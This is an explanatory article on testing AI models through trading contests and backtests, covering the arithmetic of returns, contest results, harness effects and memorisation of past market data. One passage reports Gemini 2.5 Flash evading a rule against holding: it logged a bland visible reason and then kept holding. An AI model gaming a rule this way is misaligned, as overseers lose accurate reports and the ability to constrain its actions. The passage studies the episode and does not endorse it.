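# What trading profits can and cannot reveal about an AI system's capabilities

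## Why trading is proposed as a test of AI systems

A trading benchmark is a test in which an AI model receives money, real or simulated, and trades with it for days or months. The organisers rank the models by what they earned. Most entrants are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The markets range from company shares and cryptocurrencies to bets on elections. The best-known of these tests is Alpha Arena, from the AI research company Nof1. Its October 2025 launch post, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, describes six LLMs trading cryptocurrency contracts with $10,000 each and no human help. Researchers published at least four more such tests by the end of that year.

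Trading is appealing as a test partly because anyone can understand the result, such as a model turning $10,000 into $13,000. But a profit like that can have many causes, and only some of them have to do with the model.

### The vocabulary of a trading result

Going long means buying something in the hope that its price will rise. An investor who buys a share at $50 and sells it at $75 gains $25. A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and later buys it back to return it to the lender. The SEC, which regulates US stock markets, gives an example in its *Investor Bulletin* on short sales: an investor who shorts a share at $60 gains $20 if the price falls to $40 and loses $20 if it rises to $80. A short seller's possible loss has no limit because the price can keep rising, while a buyer who pays in full can lose only the purchase price.

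The return is the profit or loss as a percentage of the money at stake at the start, so $10,000 that grows to $10,800 has returned 8%. Leverage means holding a position larger than one's own capital, usually by borrowing. The SEC's *Leveraged Investing Strategies* gives the example of a buyer who puts up $25 and borrows $25 to buy a $50 share. If the share rises to $75, the return is 100% before interest, compared with 50% without borrowing. If it falls to $15, the buyer loses the whole $25 and still owes the broker $10. Alpha Arena's entrants traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and allow long or short positions with leverage. At twenty times leverage, a 5% move in the wrong direction is enough to wipe out the money behind the position.

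Volatility is the usual measure of how bumpy the ride was. It is the standard deviation of returns, roughly their typical distance from their own average. A fund that averages 8% a year, and in about two years out of three lands between −8% and 24%, has a volatility of 16%. The Sharpe ratio combines the two numbers. The economist William Sharpe, in *Articles and Papers*, the list of publications on his Stanford site, describes it as a measure of return per unit of risk:

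Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on cash) ÷ volatility

With cash paying 4%, the fund above has a Sharpe ratio of (8 − 4) ÷ 16 = 0.25 per year. If its manager doubles every position with money borrowed at 4%, the average return rises to 12% and the volatility to 32%, but the ratio stays at 0.25. A trader can therefore raise returns by borrowing more, without trading any better and without changing the Sharpe ratio. For a similar reason, Nof1 showed each model its Sharpe ratio at every decision, to discourage it from pursuing profit only by taking more risk.

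A return also needs something to stand next to. A benchmark portfolio is a simple holding that requires no skill, such as an index fund; a trader who made 8% while the index fund made 10% would have done better to stay in bed. For Alpha Arena the obvious choice was to buy bitcoin and hold it, which Empire's *AI trades on Hyperliquid*, a cryptocurrency newsletter, called arguably the simplest crypto strategy of all. (The word "benchmark" on its own, here and in AI research generally, means a test of models.)

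*Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes the standard prediction market contract, which pays a fixed amount, such as $1, if a specific event happens and nothing if it does not. People commonly interpret a price of $0.60 as a 60% chance that the event will happen, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. Suppose a trader has good reason to think the chance is 65%. If that estimate is right, each contract costs 60 cents and pays 65 cents on average, so the trader's expected profit, or edge, is 5 cents per contract. The trader has an edge only if their estimate is more accurate than the price. If the true chance is 60%, the expected profit is zero.

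### The proponents' argument

AI researchers mostly test models on fixed sets of questions. Nof1 argues that these questions soon end up in the text on which companies train the next models, so many models score highly from memory and the tests no longer distinguish better models from good ones. Bitcoin Magazine adds that slight changes to some tests have produced radically different scores, as one would expect if models had memorised the answers. Nof1 proposes testing decisions "in real-world, dynamic, competitive environments" instead, and hopes Alpha Arena will move the culture of AI research in that direction. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says, "Most AI benchmarks test knowledge, our goal is to test judgement", as quoted in ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025).

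On leakage the argument is sound. No training set contains next week's prices.

Proponents also like markets because they are adversarial. A trader competes for money against other people who adapt, which should keep the test from saturating, as a fixed benchmark does when every good model scores near the maximum. *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina, traces Nof1's thinking to the game-playing systems of the AI laboratory DeepMind, with the difference that a game's rules stay fixed while a market changes as the agents in it improve. But because a trading score depends on the opposition, it can fall from one year to the next even if the model hasn't changed.

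Trading also needs nobody to judge whether an answer was good, since the price or the event settles it. Errors lose money in proportion to how much the model staked on them, whereas a wrong exam answer usually loses the same marks whether it was given confidently or hesitantly. Nazari (2025) makes this the centre of the case for trading in *Financial Markets*, a talk for the trading firm Susquehanna at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Nazari argues that markets couple prediction with action under real risk, and so expose models that have merely fitted the past. *StockBench* (2025) makes the more modest argument that question-and-answer tests measure what a model knows about finance but miss how it behaves when prices move.

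A variant of the argument, dating back to at least 2024, when GPT-4o was a leading model, favours prediction markets over stocks. The proposal then was to give several copies of an LLM a search tool, a shared notebook and the ability to run code, and have them split the work of trading on Polymarket, a large prediction market. One copy would set strategy, another would research events and another would place orders. Polymarket's contracts cover elections, sport, celebrities, science and economic data, so a model that made money across all of them would need broad knowledge and the ability to estimate probabilities well. The model might lose money at first, then learn by keeping notes on which kinds of contract to avoid.

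The test was proposed for prediction markets rather than the far larger stock market because, on this view, stock prices already reflect nearly everything that someone with an internet connection could find out. Most people cannot consistently beat the stock market, and the LLMs of 2024 were not expected to either. Prediction markets are less efficient, so even GPT-4o should be able to find a mispriced contract. The efficiency of large, busy markets is a problem for contests held in them, because if a model's best strategy is never to trade, a ranking by profit puts the idle model first.

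According to the same proposal, one advantage of profit is that it has a natural zero at about the level of the average trader. Before fees, this is true of a prediction market, because every dollar one trader wins is a dollar another has lost. In the stock market, however, a trader who breaks even in a year when the whole market rises by 20% has done much worse than average.

It also claimed that nobody can game such a test, since a model that found a trick for earning more than it should would still have made real money. That money would benefit the account's owner, but it would be less useful to a tester trying to measure the model's abilities. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scores election forecasters by how an investor who traded on their probabilities would have done. One of those profits "reflects the exchange's rules, not better forecasting".

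Researchers have since put the idea into practice. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), models trade on Kalshi, a US prediction exchange, with almost exactly the tools described in the 2024 proposal: web search, notes that carry over from one cycle to the next, and a tool for placing orders. On Polymarket, they must also search the whole exchange for contracts worth trading. Other researchers test forecasting without trading. The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* presents Prophet Arena, which tests forecasts of real events, as "a better benchmark of intelligence".

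The boldest claims for trading as a test come from people with a commercial interest in it. On its site, as quoted by Empire, Nof1 calls markets "the ultimate test of intelligence". Sina reports that the company raised $15 million in May 2026 and plans to offer the public a platform for building trading agents after it runs a second season. That season had not begun by late November 2026. The two lead investors were Karatage, a London hedge fund, and SUI Group, which TokenPost's *AI Trading Startup Nof1 Tests Whether Autonomous Models Can Beat Hedge Funds* describes as a listed company built around the Sui blockchain. Susquehanna is a trading firm. None of this makes the argument wrong, and Nof1 is frank about the limits of its first season. It expected the season to be hard for every model and warned that early success might be luck.

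### Live trading, paper trading and backtests

How much of the argument holds depends on the kind of trading tested. In live trading, the model places orders on a real exchange with real money. Paper trading uses current prices but simulated money. A backtest runs a strategy on past market data.

Only live trading has all the advantages that proponents claim for trading as a test. Nof1 chose it because paper trading, though useful as a baseline, leaves out the difficulties of execution and adverse selection, the tendency for a trader's offers to be accepted mostly by people who know something the trader doesn't. A simulator that fills every order at the displayed price doesn't reproduce the resulting losses. It also leaves out market impact, the price movement an order causes against the trader who placed it.

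Paper trading still protects against leakage, because the future is as unknown to the model as it would be with real money. A benchmark that calls itself live may use live prices but simulated trades. *AI-Trader* (2025), for example, claims to be the first fully automated, live and "data-uncontaminated" test of its kind, but its models trade in a simulation of live markets in American shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies.

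Backtests lack that protection, because a model may have read about the period during training, but they are inexpensive and repeatable. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays the recorded orders and trades from four Kalshi episodes, covering cryptocurrency, weather and sport, and charges realistic fees. Any number of agents can face the same market at different times, whereas a live contest cannot be rerun under the same conditions.

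### The model, the agent and the operation

When an entrant makes money in a live trading test, the profit is the result of a whole operation, of which the AI model is only one part. The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. To trade, it needs a harness, the software that writes its prompts, feeds it data, stores its notes and turns its replies into orders. The model and harness together make an agent. The agent, its capital, its exchange account, its data and the fee schedule it trades under make up the operation. Crediting the profit to the agent therefore takes further argument, and crediting it to the model takes even more.

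Nof1's own account shows how much the harness matters. In early versions, the prompt listed prices from newest to oldest. Despite explicit notes, several models read the list in the opposite order and misjudged the state of the market. Reversing the list fixed the problem. Early agents also traded so often that fees outweighed everything else in their results. Nof1 rewrote the prompt to require exit plans and encourage fewer, larger positions, and introduced leverage at the same time. A model's apparent patience in Alpha Arena may therefore come partly from that prompt.

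Nof1 gave every entrant the same harness, which makes the comparison between models fairer, but another harness might suit a different model. *When Agents Trade* (2025) criticizes most studies for testing models instead of agents, and it varies both. In its experiments, the agent's design affected the outcome more than the choice of model did.

An agent's profit also depends on the operation that runs it, and fees are the clearest example. Suppose an agent correctly puts the chance of an event at 63%, and a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents. The expected profit is 3 cents per contract before fees. On average, a firm that pays 1 cent in fees keeps 2 cents, while a customer who pays 4 cents loses 1 cent on the same forecast. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* describes a case of this kind from 2020, in which the leading election model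 could not have profited against the market on an exchange with high fees and a cap.

### What a profit is made of

A profit can be split up as follows:

profit = market movement + (edge × bet size) − costs + luck

Market movement is what the trader's positions gained or lost because the market rose or fell overall. Edge times bet size is the additional profit the trader could expect from having a more accurate estimate than the market price and betting on it. Costs include fees, interest and market impact. Luck is the remaining difference between the actual result and the expected one. Edge depends on how good the other traders are, and on having better information than they do and acting on it first, so a forecast that is worth a lot in a market with little competition can be worth nothing in a crowded one.

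In one of the first trades in Alpha Arena, leverage turned a 2.8% rise in the price of bitcoin into a gain of nearly 18% for a trading account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had about $10,259 in the account when it bought 0.62 bitcoin for $66,978, six and a half times the account's value. Over almost 16 hours the harness consulted the model 443 times, and each time it kept the position. When the price crossed the target set at the start, the software automatically sold the bitcoin for $68,844. Empire gives the profit as $1,807, which is $59 less than the difference between the purchase and sale amounts, presumably because of fees. Someone who held $10,259 of bitcoin without leverage over the same hours would have made about $286. One trade is not enough to tell whether Claude had any edge.

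The arithmetic is simpler for a prediction-market contract, because there is usually no general market movement to subtract. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 60 cents each when the true chance is 65%, and pays $10 in fees. The edge is worth $50. If the event happens, the contracts pay $1,000 and the profit is $390, made up of $50 of edge, minus $10 of costs, plus $350 of luck. If it does not happen, the trader loses $610, with the same edge and costs but $650 of bad luck. The account statement will show the profit or loss and the fees, but not the $50 edge, because outside a made-up example nobody knows the true chance.

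## How live trading contests for AI models work, and their results

Every two to three minutes, Alpha Arena's harness sent each model a description of the market and the model's own account. The model replied with an order or a decision to wait, and the harness passed any order to Hyperliquid, the cryptocurrency exchange that hosted the first season. The models had no access to news or web search, and no record of their earlier decisions apart from the details of positions they still held.

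### One decision, step by step

Nof1 published one trade in full, a bitcoin trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude received the prompt at 10:10 a.m. New York time on 19 October 2025, 40 hours after trading began. The first part of the prompt was the same for every model and covered expected fees, position sizes and the format of the reply. The second part contained current data. For each of six coins, it listed the last ten prices at three-minute intervals, some longer-term figures at four-hour intervals, trading volume and several technical indicators, which are quantities traders calculate from past prices. One indicator, the relative strength index (RSI), runs from 0 to 100 and is high when recent price moves have mostly been upward. Bitcoin stood at $107,982.50, with a short-term RSI of 63. Claude had $8,309 in available cash and an open bet on the coin XRP that was $493 in profit.

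Claude wrote out its reasoning before answering. It went through the coins one at a time, judged that bitcoin was rising out of a narrow price range, and considered putting up $3,323, or 40% of its cash, at twenty times leverage. That would buy about $66,500 worth, or 0.62 bitcoin. The rules allowed it to open a long position, open a short one, hold, or close, and Claude chose to go long. In its reply, it set a profit target of $111,000 and a stop loss of $106,361, the prices at which the position would close automatically to take the gain or limit the loss. It also said the plan would be void if the four-hour RSI fell back below 40, listed $997 as the money at risk, and gave a confidence of 0.72 with a few sentences of justification.

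Claude bought at $108,026. From there the target was $2,974 away and the stop $1,665 away, so it stood to gain about $1,840 or lose about $1,030 before fees. Even a price that wanders with no trend has a fair chance of reaching the target first:

chance of target before stop = distance to stop ÷ (distance to stop + distance to target) = 1,665 ÷ 4,639 = 36%

The bet breaks even before fees if it has a 36% chance of reaching the target. If Claude's 0.72 was its estimate of that chance, the bet's expected profit was more than $1,000 on an account of $10,259. There is little reason to trust the 0.72 that much, because Nof1 found that Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, with no apparent connection to how well they traded.

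Once the position was open, the rules let Claude hold or close it, but not add to it or reduce it. At 1:54 the next morning, bitcoin was $142.50 from the target. Claude noticed and decided to let the automatic exit close the position. This one position had produced 86% of the account's growth since the previous morning. The account was worth $12,296 by then, but had fallen to $6,919 two weeks later.

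### Season 1: six models, 17 days

The entrants were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Each had $10,000 of real money and could use leverage of up to twenty times. The season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025, and only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Qwen3-Max, made a profit.

Press accounts differ on the size of the losses. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives dollar figures that match the percentages in Sina's article. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives different balances for all four losing models and attributes the figures to Nof1's founder.

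| Model | Return | Final balance | ForkLog's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The first set of balances is probably right. A balance of $4,126 would mean that GPT-5 lost 59%, but the organisers announced a loss of more than 62%, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. ForkLog also mentions that the contest's website showed worse results. In the first set, the six accounts together lost 28% of their money.

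The choice of end date decided the winner. On 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both about doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) estimates that about one random trader in ten would do as well. On 31 October DeepSeek led, up 48% to Qwen's 31%, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. Three days later Qwen had won and DeepSeek's gain had fallen to 5%, although neither model had changed.

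Most of Gemini's loss came from its positions rather than from trading fees. Over-trading is usually blamed for the losses, and Gemini is the usual example because it made 238 trades to Qwen's 43 and Claude's 38. But it paid $1,331 in fees, according to Protos, which is less than a quarter of what it lost. Without fees, it would still have been down by more than $4,300. Qwen paid the most in fees, $1,654, or about $38 per trade compared with Gemini's $6, which suggests that Qwen's positions were several times larger.

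Every model, including the winner, made a profit on only 25% to 30% of its trades. A low win rate doesn't prove bad forecasting, because a trader who sets distant profit targets and close stop-losses, as Claude did with bitcoin, will lose on most trades and can still profit overall.

### Season 1.5: eight models, four sets of rules

Nof1 ran a follow-up contest for two weeks from 20 November 2025. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro replaced their predecessors, Grok 4.20 joined Grok 4, and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was new. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.1 and Qwen3-Max returned. The models now traded tokens that track the Nasdaq index and six American technology shares, including Nvidia and Tesla. Sina points out that the tokens' liquidity and settlement rules differ from those of an ordinary share account.

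Each model received $10,000 in each of four parallel contests:

- New Baseline had no additional constraints.
- Monk Mode forced the models to use strict stop losses.
- Situational Awareness showed each model its rivals' account values and ranks.
- Max Leverage loosened the limit on leverage.

Season 1.5 had eight models in four contests, for a total of 32 results. Six were profitable, and the combined $320,000 shrank by about a third, according to a Bloomberg report that ThinkAdvisor republished. A press release from SUI Group, one of Nof1's investors, incorrectly describes the 32 results as the total for both seasons. With season 1 included, eight of 38 results were profitable.

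Grok 4.20 did best. Over the two weeks, it made 34.6% in Situational Awareness but 12.1% across its four accounts combined, so the other three accounts averaged under 5%.

In principle the four contests form an experiment, because the same model trades the same assets under different rules, but each model ran only once under each set. Grok 4.20 placed just 158 trades in Situational Awareness, and Sina notes that it is unclear from the data whether seeing its rivals' standings made it cautious. Repeated runs would help, because identical agents can get quite different results. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran the same model repeatedly over past periods in the American stock market. Pairs of runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

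All Alpha Arena results so far are for models from 2025, and season 2 has yet to begin. Nof1 plans to give the models in that season web search, more time to reason and the ability to take several steps per decision. It also wants a longer contest, with simple strategies such as buy-and-hold as controls. According to SUI Group, Nof1 will develop its own models for the season, so the results may be of little use for judging the latest releases from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

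### Contests with other markets and other rules

Losing money on leveraged cryptocurrency over 17 days is something humans manage without difficulty. Other contests use calmer markets, more models or more accounts.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), the largest comparison of models, ran 21 models for 50 days on current prices with simulated money. One portfolio held shares in 15 large American companies, such as Apple, Walmart and ExxonMobil. The other held contracts from ten markets on Polymarket, with questions such as whether the US would enter a recession in 2025. The models received prices, their holdings and summaries of recent news. They replied with the percentage of the portfolio to put in each asset, such as 50% Nvidia and 50% cash, and the software adjusted the portfolio to match. The models could not go short or borrow.

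This format also makes trading free. Suppose a model has $500 in Nvidia and $500 in cash, and Nvidia rises by 10%. The portfolio is now worth $1,050. If the model's next output is again an even split, the software moves $25 from Nvidia to cash, and the portfolio is still worth $1,050. Replacing the whole portfolio every day would also be free. Frequent trading cost Alpha Arena's entrants thousands of dollars in fees, so the two contests could rank the same models differently even if the models behaved identically.

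Yu and colleagues compared the results with LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. Models near the top of LMArena did not trade better than the rest. The researchers conclude that ordinary tests do not measure something that trading requires. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) let agents trade American shares hourly with $10,000 of simulated money from November 2025. It similarly reports that models that can explain finance well often struggle to trade, which it calls the "Capabilities-Performance Paradox".

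The gap may be real, but a short contest would produce one anyway. Luck adds noise to the returns, and noise weakens any correlation with them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the differences in returns that is due to skill)

Suppose, for illustration, that skill accounts for 4% of the variance in models' returns over 50 days, and that the chat ranking measures that skill perfectly. The ranking's correlation with skill is then 1, but its expected correlation with returns is only √0.04 = 0.2. With 21 models, chance alone typically produces correlations of about that size, in either direction, so a perfect measure of trading skill could look useless in a contest of this length. Nobody knows the real percentage, and until someone does, a missing correlation is weak evidence that chat rankings and trading skill are unrelated.

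AI-Trader, the simulation of live share and cryptocurrency markets, reached a similar conclusion with six models. The models received minimal context and had to search for market information themselves. Most earned poor returns and managed risk badly, and general ability did not reliably translate into trading ability. Models that controlled their risks performed more consistently across markets. The agents also beat the market more easily where trading was highly liquid than where government policy drove prices.

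The University of Hong Kong's business school ran a contest called Agentic Trader in live foreign exchange markets. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, presents the contest as a way to find the best trader among models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. Qwen came first again, with a gain of 9.9%, and HKU reports that results varied widely between models. Qwen's wins in two different markets may not reflect greater skill, because a model that takes large positions, as Qwen did in Alpha Arena, will finish near the top or the bottom more often than a cautious model with the same skill. Qwen did not win Alpha Arena's season 1.5.

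Most contests give each model one account, but *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes thousands of accounts. For 21 days in February and March 2026, Qwen3-235B traded with real money through 3,505 accounts, each with funds, settings and strategies supplied by users. It traded twelve memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose value comes mainly from jokes and popularity. A second group of agents traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid from June to August, mostly with simulated money. Neither group showed any ability to predict the direction of prices, and the second lost money and did worse than a comparison group of ordinary retail traders. These results are stronger evidence against an edge than a single losing account would be, although many of the same chance price movements affect thousands of accounts in the same market. They apply only to these models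 with these tools, and Qwen3-235B was far from the strongest model of early 2026.

The broadest survey is by Jim Moran, co-founder of the data company YipitData, who tracked 11 market contests for AI models on his blog, Flat Circle. According to ThinkAdvisor, at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. The first finding is nearly worthless as evidence of skill. If eight models each had an independent 30% chance of making a profit, at least one would do so 94% of the time. The median is more informative because it doesn't depend on picking the winner afterwards. It shows that most models lost money, but not whether they did worse than the market.

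Moran considers most of these experiments too short and noisy for firm conclusions, and expects the same agents to do better inside a good hedge fund. Public contests may also miss the best AI traders. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, tracks AI trading bots and has seen none with a lasting edge. But he expects the first people who find such an edge to keep quiet, because trading on it would pay better than gaining followers.

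Live trading contests are a poor place to look for results on the newest models. The closest thing to a live profit test of the late-2026 generation involved running businesses. In an experiment by the company Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours from 30 November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The ranking rewarded Astra for spending little, much as a trading contest rewards inactivity when the idle model wins. Spending little may have been sensible, but the result doesn't show whether Astra could run a business with more time, or how any of these models would trade.

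### Trading styles

Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said after season 1 that the models had shown consistent biases, "something like an investing 'personality'". Before the contest opened, Nof1 had seen many of these biases in trial runs that used the same prompt for every model.

| Model | Habits in trial runs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | Largest positions, one or two at a time; closest stops and targets; highest stated confidence |
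| DeepSeek v3.1 | Distant stops and targets |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hardly ever short; one or two positions at a time |
| Grok 4 | Often short; longest holding times; usually the fewest trades |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Often short; most trades; sometimes abandoned its own exit plan early |
| GPT-5 | Often short; much smaller positions than Qwen; lowest stated confidence |

Some of these habits carried over to season 1.5. Azhang told Bloomberg that Claude again favored long positions, while Gemini readily took short positions and Qwen readily used high leverage. Doug Clinton, whose firm Intelligent Alpha runs a fund driven by LLMs, says the models have personalities that a manager must handle much as they would a human analyst's. Telling a model about its bias can improve its results.

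Sina's article goes further and argues that these patterns deserve more attention than the ranking. There is a good statistical reason for this, because Season 1 produced only one final balance per model but about 11,000 decisions, assuming each model made them as often as Claude did during its bitcoin trade. Two weeks is long enough to show that Claude rarely goes short, though not nearly long enough to show whether this is a good strategy. The number of decisions does exaggerate the evidence, since Claude's 443 consecutive decisions to hold bitcoin were in effect one decision repeated. Two newer benchmarks also look beyond the ranking. *LiveMACE* (2026) evaluates agents' trading process, and *FIDES-Live* (2026) evaluates their behaviour over a sequence of trades.

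But the styles are less stable than the word "personality" suggests. Qwen3-Max made 43 trades in the 17 days of season 1, and 1,418 in two weeks of season 1.5 under the Situational Awareness rules alone. The model was the same, but the assets, the prompt and the market had changed.

*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, 2026) found instability even without such changes. Models that traded directly behaved very differently from one run to the next, and sometimes reversed a decision at the next step for no good reason. Their actions stayed inconsistent even on settings meant to remove all randomness from the output. Zhang concludes that many existing trading benchmarks cannot compare models meaningfully, and proposes having models design trading strategies instead of placing each trade. A model can lean towards long positions in every run and still choose different coins at different times in each, so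 these findings conflict with Nof1's account less than they may seem to.

Nof1 also found that small changes in wording affected the models. Using both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing made them act inconsistently and sometimes kept them from deciding at all. Models had trouble with their own notes as well. GPT-5 wrote a condition into an exit plan and later treated its meaning as unclear. A small Qwen model planned to take its profit at a gain of 0.5% but wrote down a price only 0.3% above its purchase price. It later identified the mismatch and, after some hesitation, kept the position.

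One trial showed behavior closer to evasion. Nof1 temporarily barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. Its private reasoning included complaints about the limit. The model then used a different command to announce a trading plan, entered a bland reason for it in the field that Nof1 could see, and went back to holding. This followed the rule's wording but defeated its purpose. A table of returns would not have shown this, and a firm considering giving a model control of its money would probably find it more useful to know than whether the model finished third or fourth.

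A model's trading behaviour is not a measure of its skill. In season 1, Claude and Qwen made almost the same number of trades and both tended to hold only one or two positions, but Claude lost 31% while Qwen gained 22%. Ross suspects that the models' distinct styles come only from each model's bias towards certain words in its output. Sina concedes that season 1 cannot separate a model's own tendencies from the effect of the prompt, which can be large. When Wang added a single rule about cash to the prompt of an agent based on a GPT model, the share of its money in stocks fell by 30 percentage points, and it fell in all six paired runs.

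## Tests on past market data, where the model may know the outcome

Wang used past market data, which made it possible to measure how much identical agents differ. In a backtest, a researcher can run a model through a rally, a slump and a crash, then change one sentence of the prompt and run it again. Wang's study consisted of 91 runs of six models, covering 2020, 2022 and most of 2026.

The drawback of testing on past market data is that people and models know what happened. The model may have read about the period in training. The researcher may have picked the stocks knowing which companies did well, or tried ten strategies and published only the best. All of these raise the reported return without improving the trading.

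### What models remember

A language model's training cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. For GPT-4o, that date is October 2023. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for economic figures, giving it only the name of the series and the date. Its answers for the monthly US unemployment rate from 1990 to the cutoff were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points. For some dates it gave the exact level of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies' shares. For months after the cutoff, its average error on unemployment was nearly nine times as large.

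Wang ran a similar test on individual stocks. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, guessed how stocks had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

Even if researchers remove all later information from the inputs, a model can still use what it learned about later events in training. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 newspaper article about housing. A model trained only on text up to that year might classify the article as optimistic, while one trained on text about the 2008 crisis might classify it as negative.

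### How four remembered days can rescue a worthless strategy

A model can look good by remembering only a little. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) reports that large American stocks move 2.7 times as much on earnings days, when companies announce their quarterly results, as on ordinary days. Suppose an agent bets $100,000 on one stock every day for a year of 250 trading days, tossing a coin to pick the direction. The stock moves up or down by 1% on ordinary days and by 2.7% on its four earnings days. The expected profit before costs is zero.

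Now suppose the model remembers how the stock reacted to those four announcements, and nothing else. Leaving out interest on cash:

expected return = 4 × 2.7% = 10.8%

volatility = √(246 × 1² + 4 × 2.7²) ≈ 16.6%

Sharpe ratio = 10.8 ÷ 16.6 ≈ 0.65

The fund in the earlier example had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.25. The agent's win rate would not look suspicious, because the agent would be right on an average of 127 days out of 250, or 50.8%. If it spreads the same money over 20 stocks and remembers four days for each, the expected return stays at 10.8%, but the gains and losses from the coin tosses largely cancel out. Volatility falls to 3.7% and the Sharpe ratio rises to about 2.9, which would be an extraordinary record for a human trader.

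### How much of the profit is memory

A model can know an outcome and still fail to trade on it, so researchers have also measured the effect on profits. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, using Nasdaq-100 stocks. The agents traded in the second and third quarters of 2021, before the model's cutoff, and in the last two quarters of 2024, after it. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods (13.8% and 13.4%), but in the later one the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower.

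Li and colleagues write that the return "collapses to a statistical zero" after the cutoff, a stronger claim than these figures support, since between 28% and 50% of the earlier return remained. Two half-years can also differ in more than the market's total return, such as in which stocks led the rise.

In another experiment, they altered the agents' inputs, for instance by replacing price histories with random ones, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. They conclude that the agents were reciting from memory. But an agent that nearly always predicts "buy" would also give mostly unchanged predictions, even if it had memorized nothing. In Wang's earnings study, for example, the small model Llama 3.2 3B bought before at least 589 of 598 announcements.

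That study has a better control. Agents decided whether to trade before announcements by 56 large American companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. They made every decision twice, once with the company's name and the dates shown and once "blind", with both hidden. For announcements before its cutoff, an agent using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 32.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per announcement when it saw the names and 1.4 when it was blind. For announcements after the cutoff, it lost 25.5 when it saw the names.

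The drop after the cutoff would prove little by itself, because buying before every announcement made 71 basis points in 2020 and lost 33 in 2026. But the blind runs covered the same markets, and comparing the results with them suggests that the model used its memory. Seeing the name raised returns by about 30 basis points before the cutoff and lowered them by about 22 after it.

Given only a stock's ticker symbol and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly called the direction of 59.2% of the announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. A model that remembered 18% of the outcomes and guessed the rest would also get about 59% right. No agent that read the news and prices got above 54.5% on the full set. Yet Luna's trading agent earned about the same whether or not it saw the names, as did the agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama. A model can evidently remember outcomes without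 using them in its trades, so researchers can't correct a backtest by subtracting a standard amount for contamination.

### Leaks that come from the researcher or the agent

Some backtests accidentally let the agent trade on news that hadn't been published yet. They match headlines to prices by date, so the agent can read a headline from 4:05 p.m. and trade at the closing price set at 4:00. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and sells short after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule made 32 basis points per trade on 2026 data. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when Wang withheld each headline until its publication time and filled orders at the next day's opening price.

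Survivorship bias comes from the choice of stocks. A list of today's large companies leaves out those that failed and favours those that have grown. A portfolio with equal amounts of each of Wang's 56 companies returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. In 2022 the portfolio lost 12.4% and the fund lost 18.6%. In 2026, the year of the study, the portfolio did slightly worse than the fund. Choosing the companies with hindsight would produce this pattern, although the equal weighting may explain part of it. An agent that bought from the list at random in 2020 would have looked like a good stock picker.

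*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites older estimates that put survivorship bias at only 0.1% to 0.9% a year. Those estimates came from studies of mutual funds, and 56 of today's giant companies are a far more selective group than the funds that stay open.

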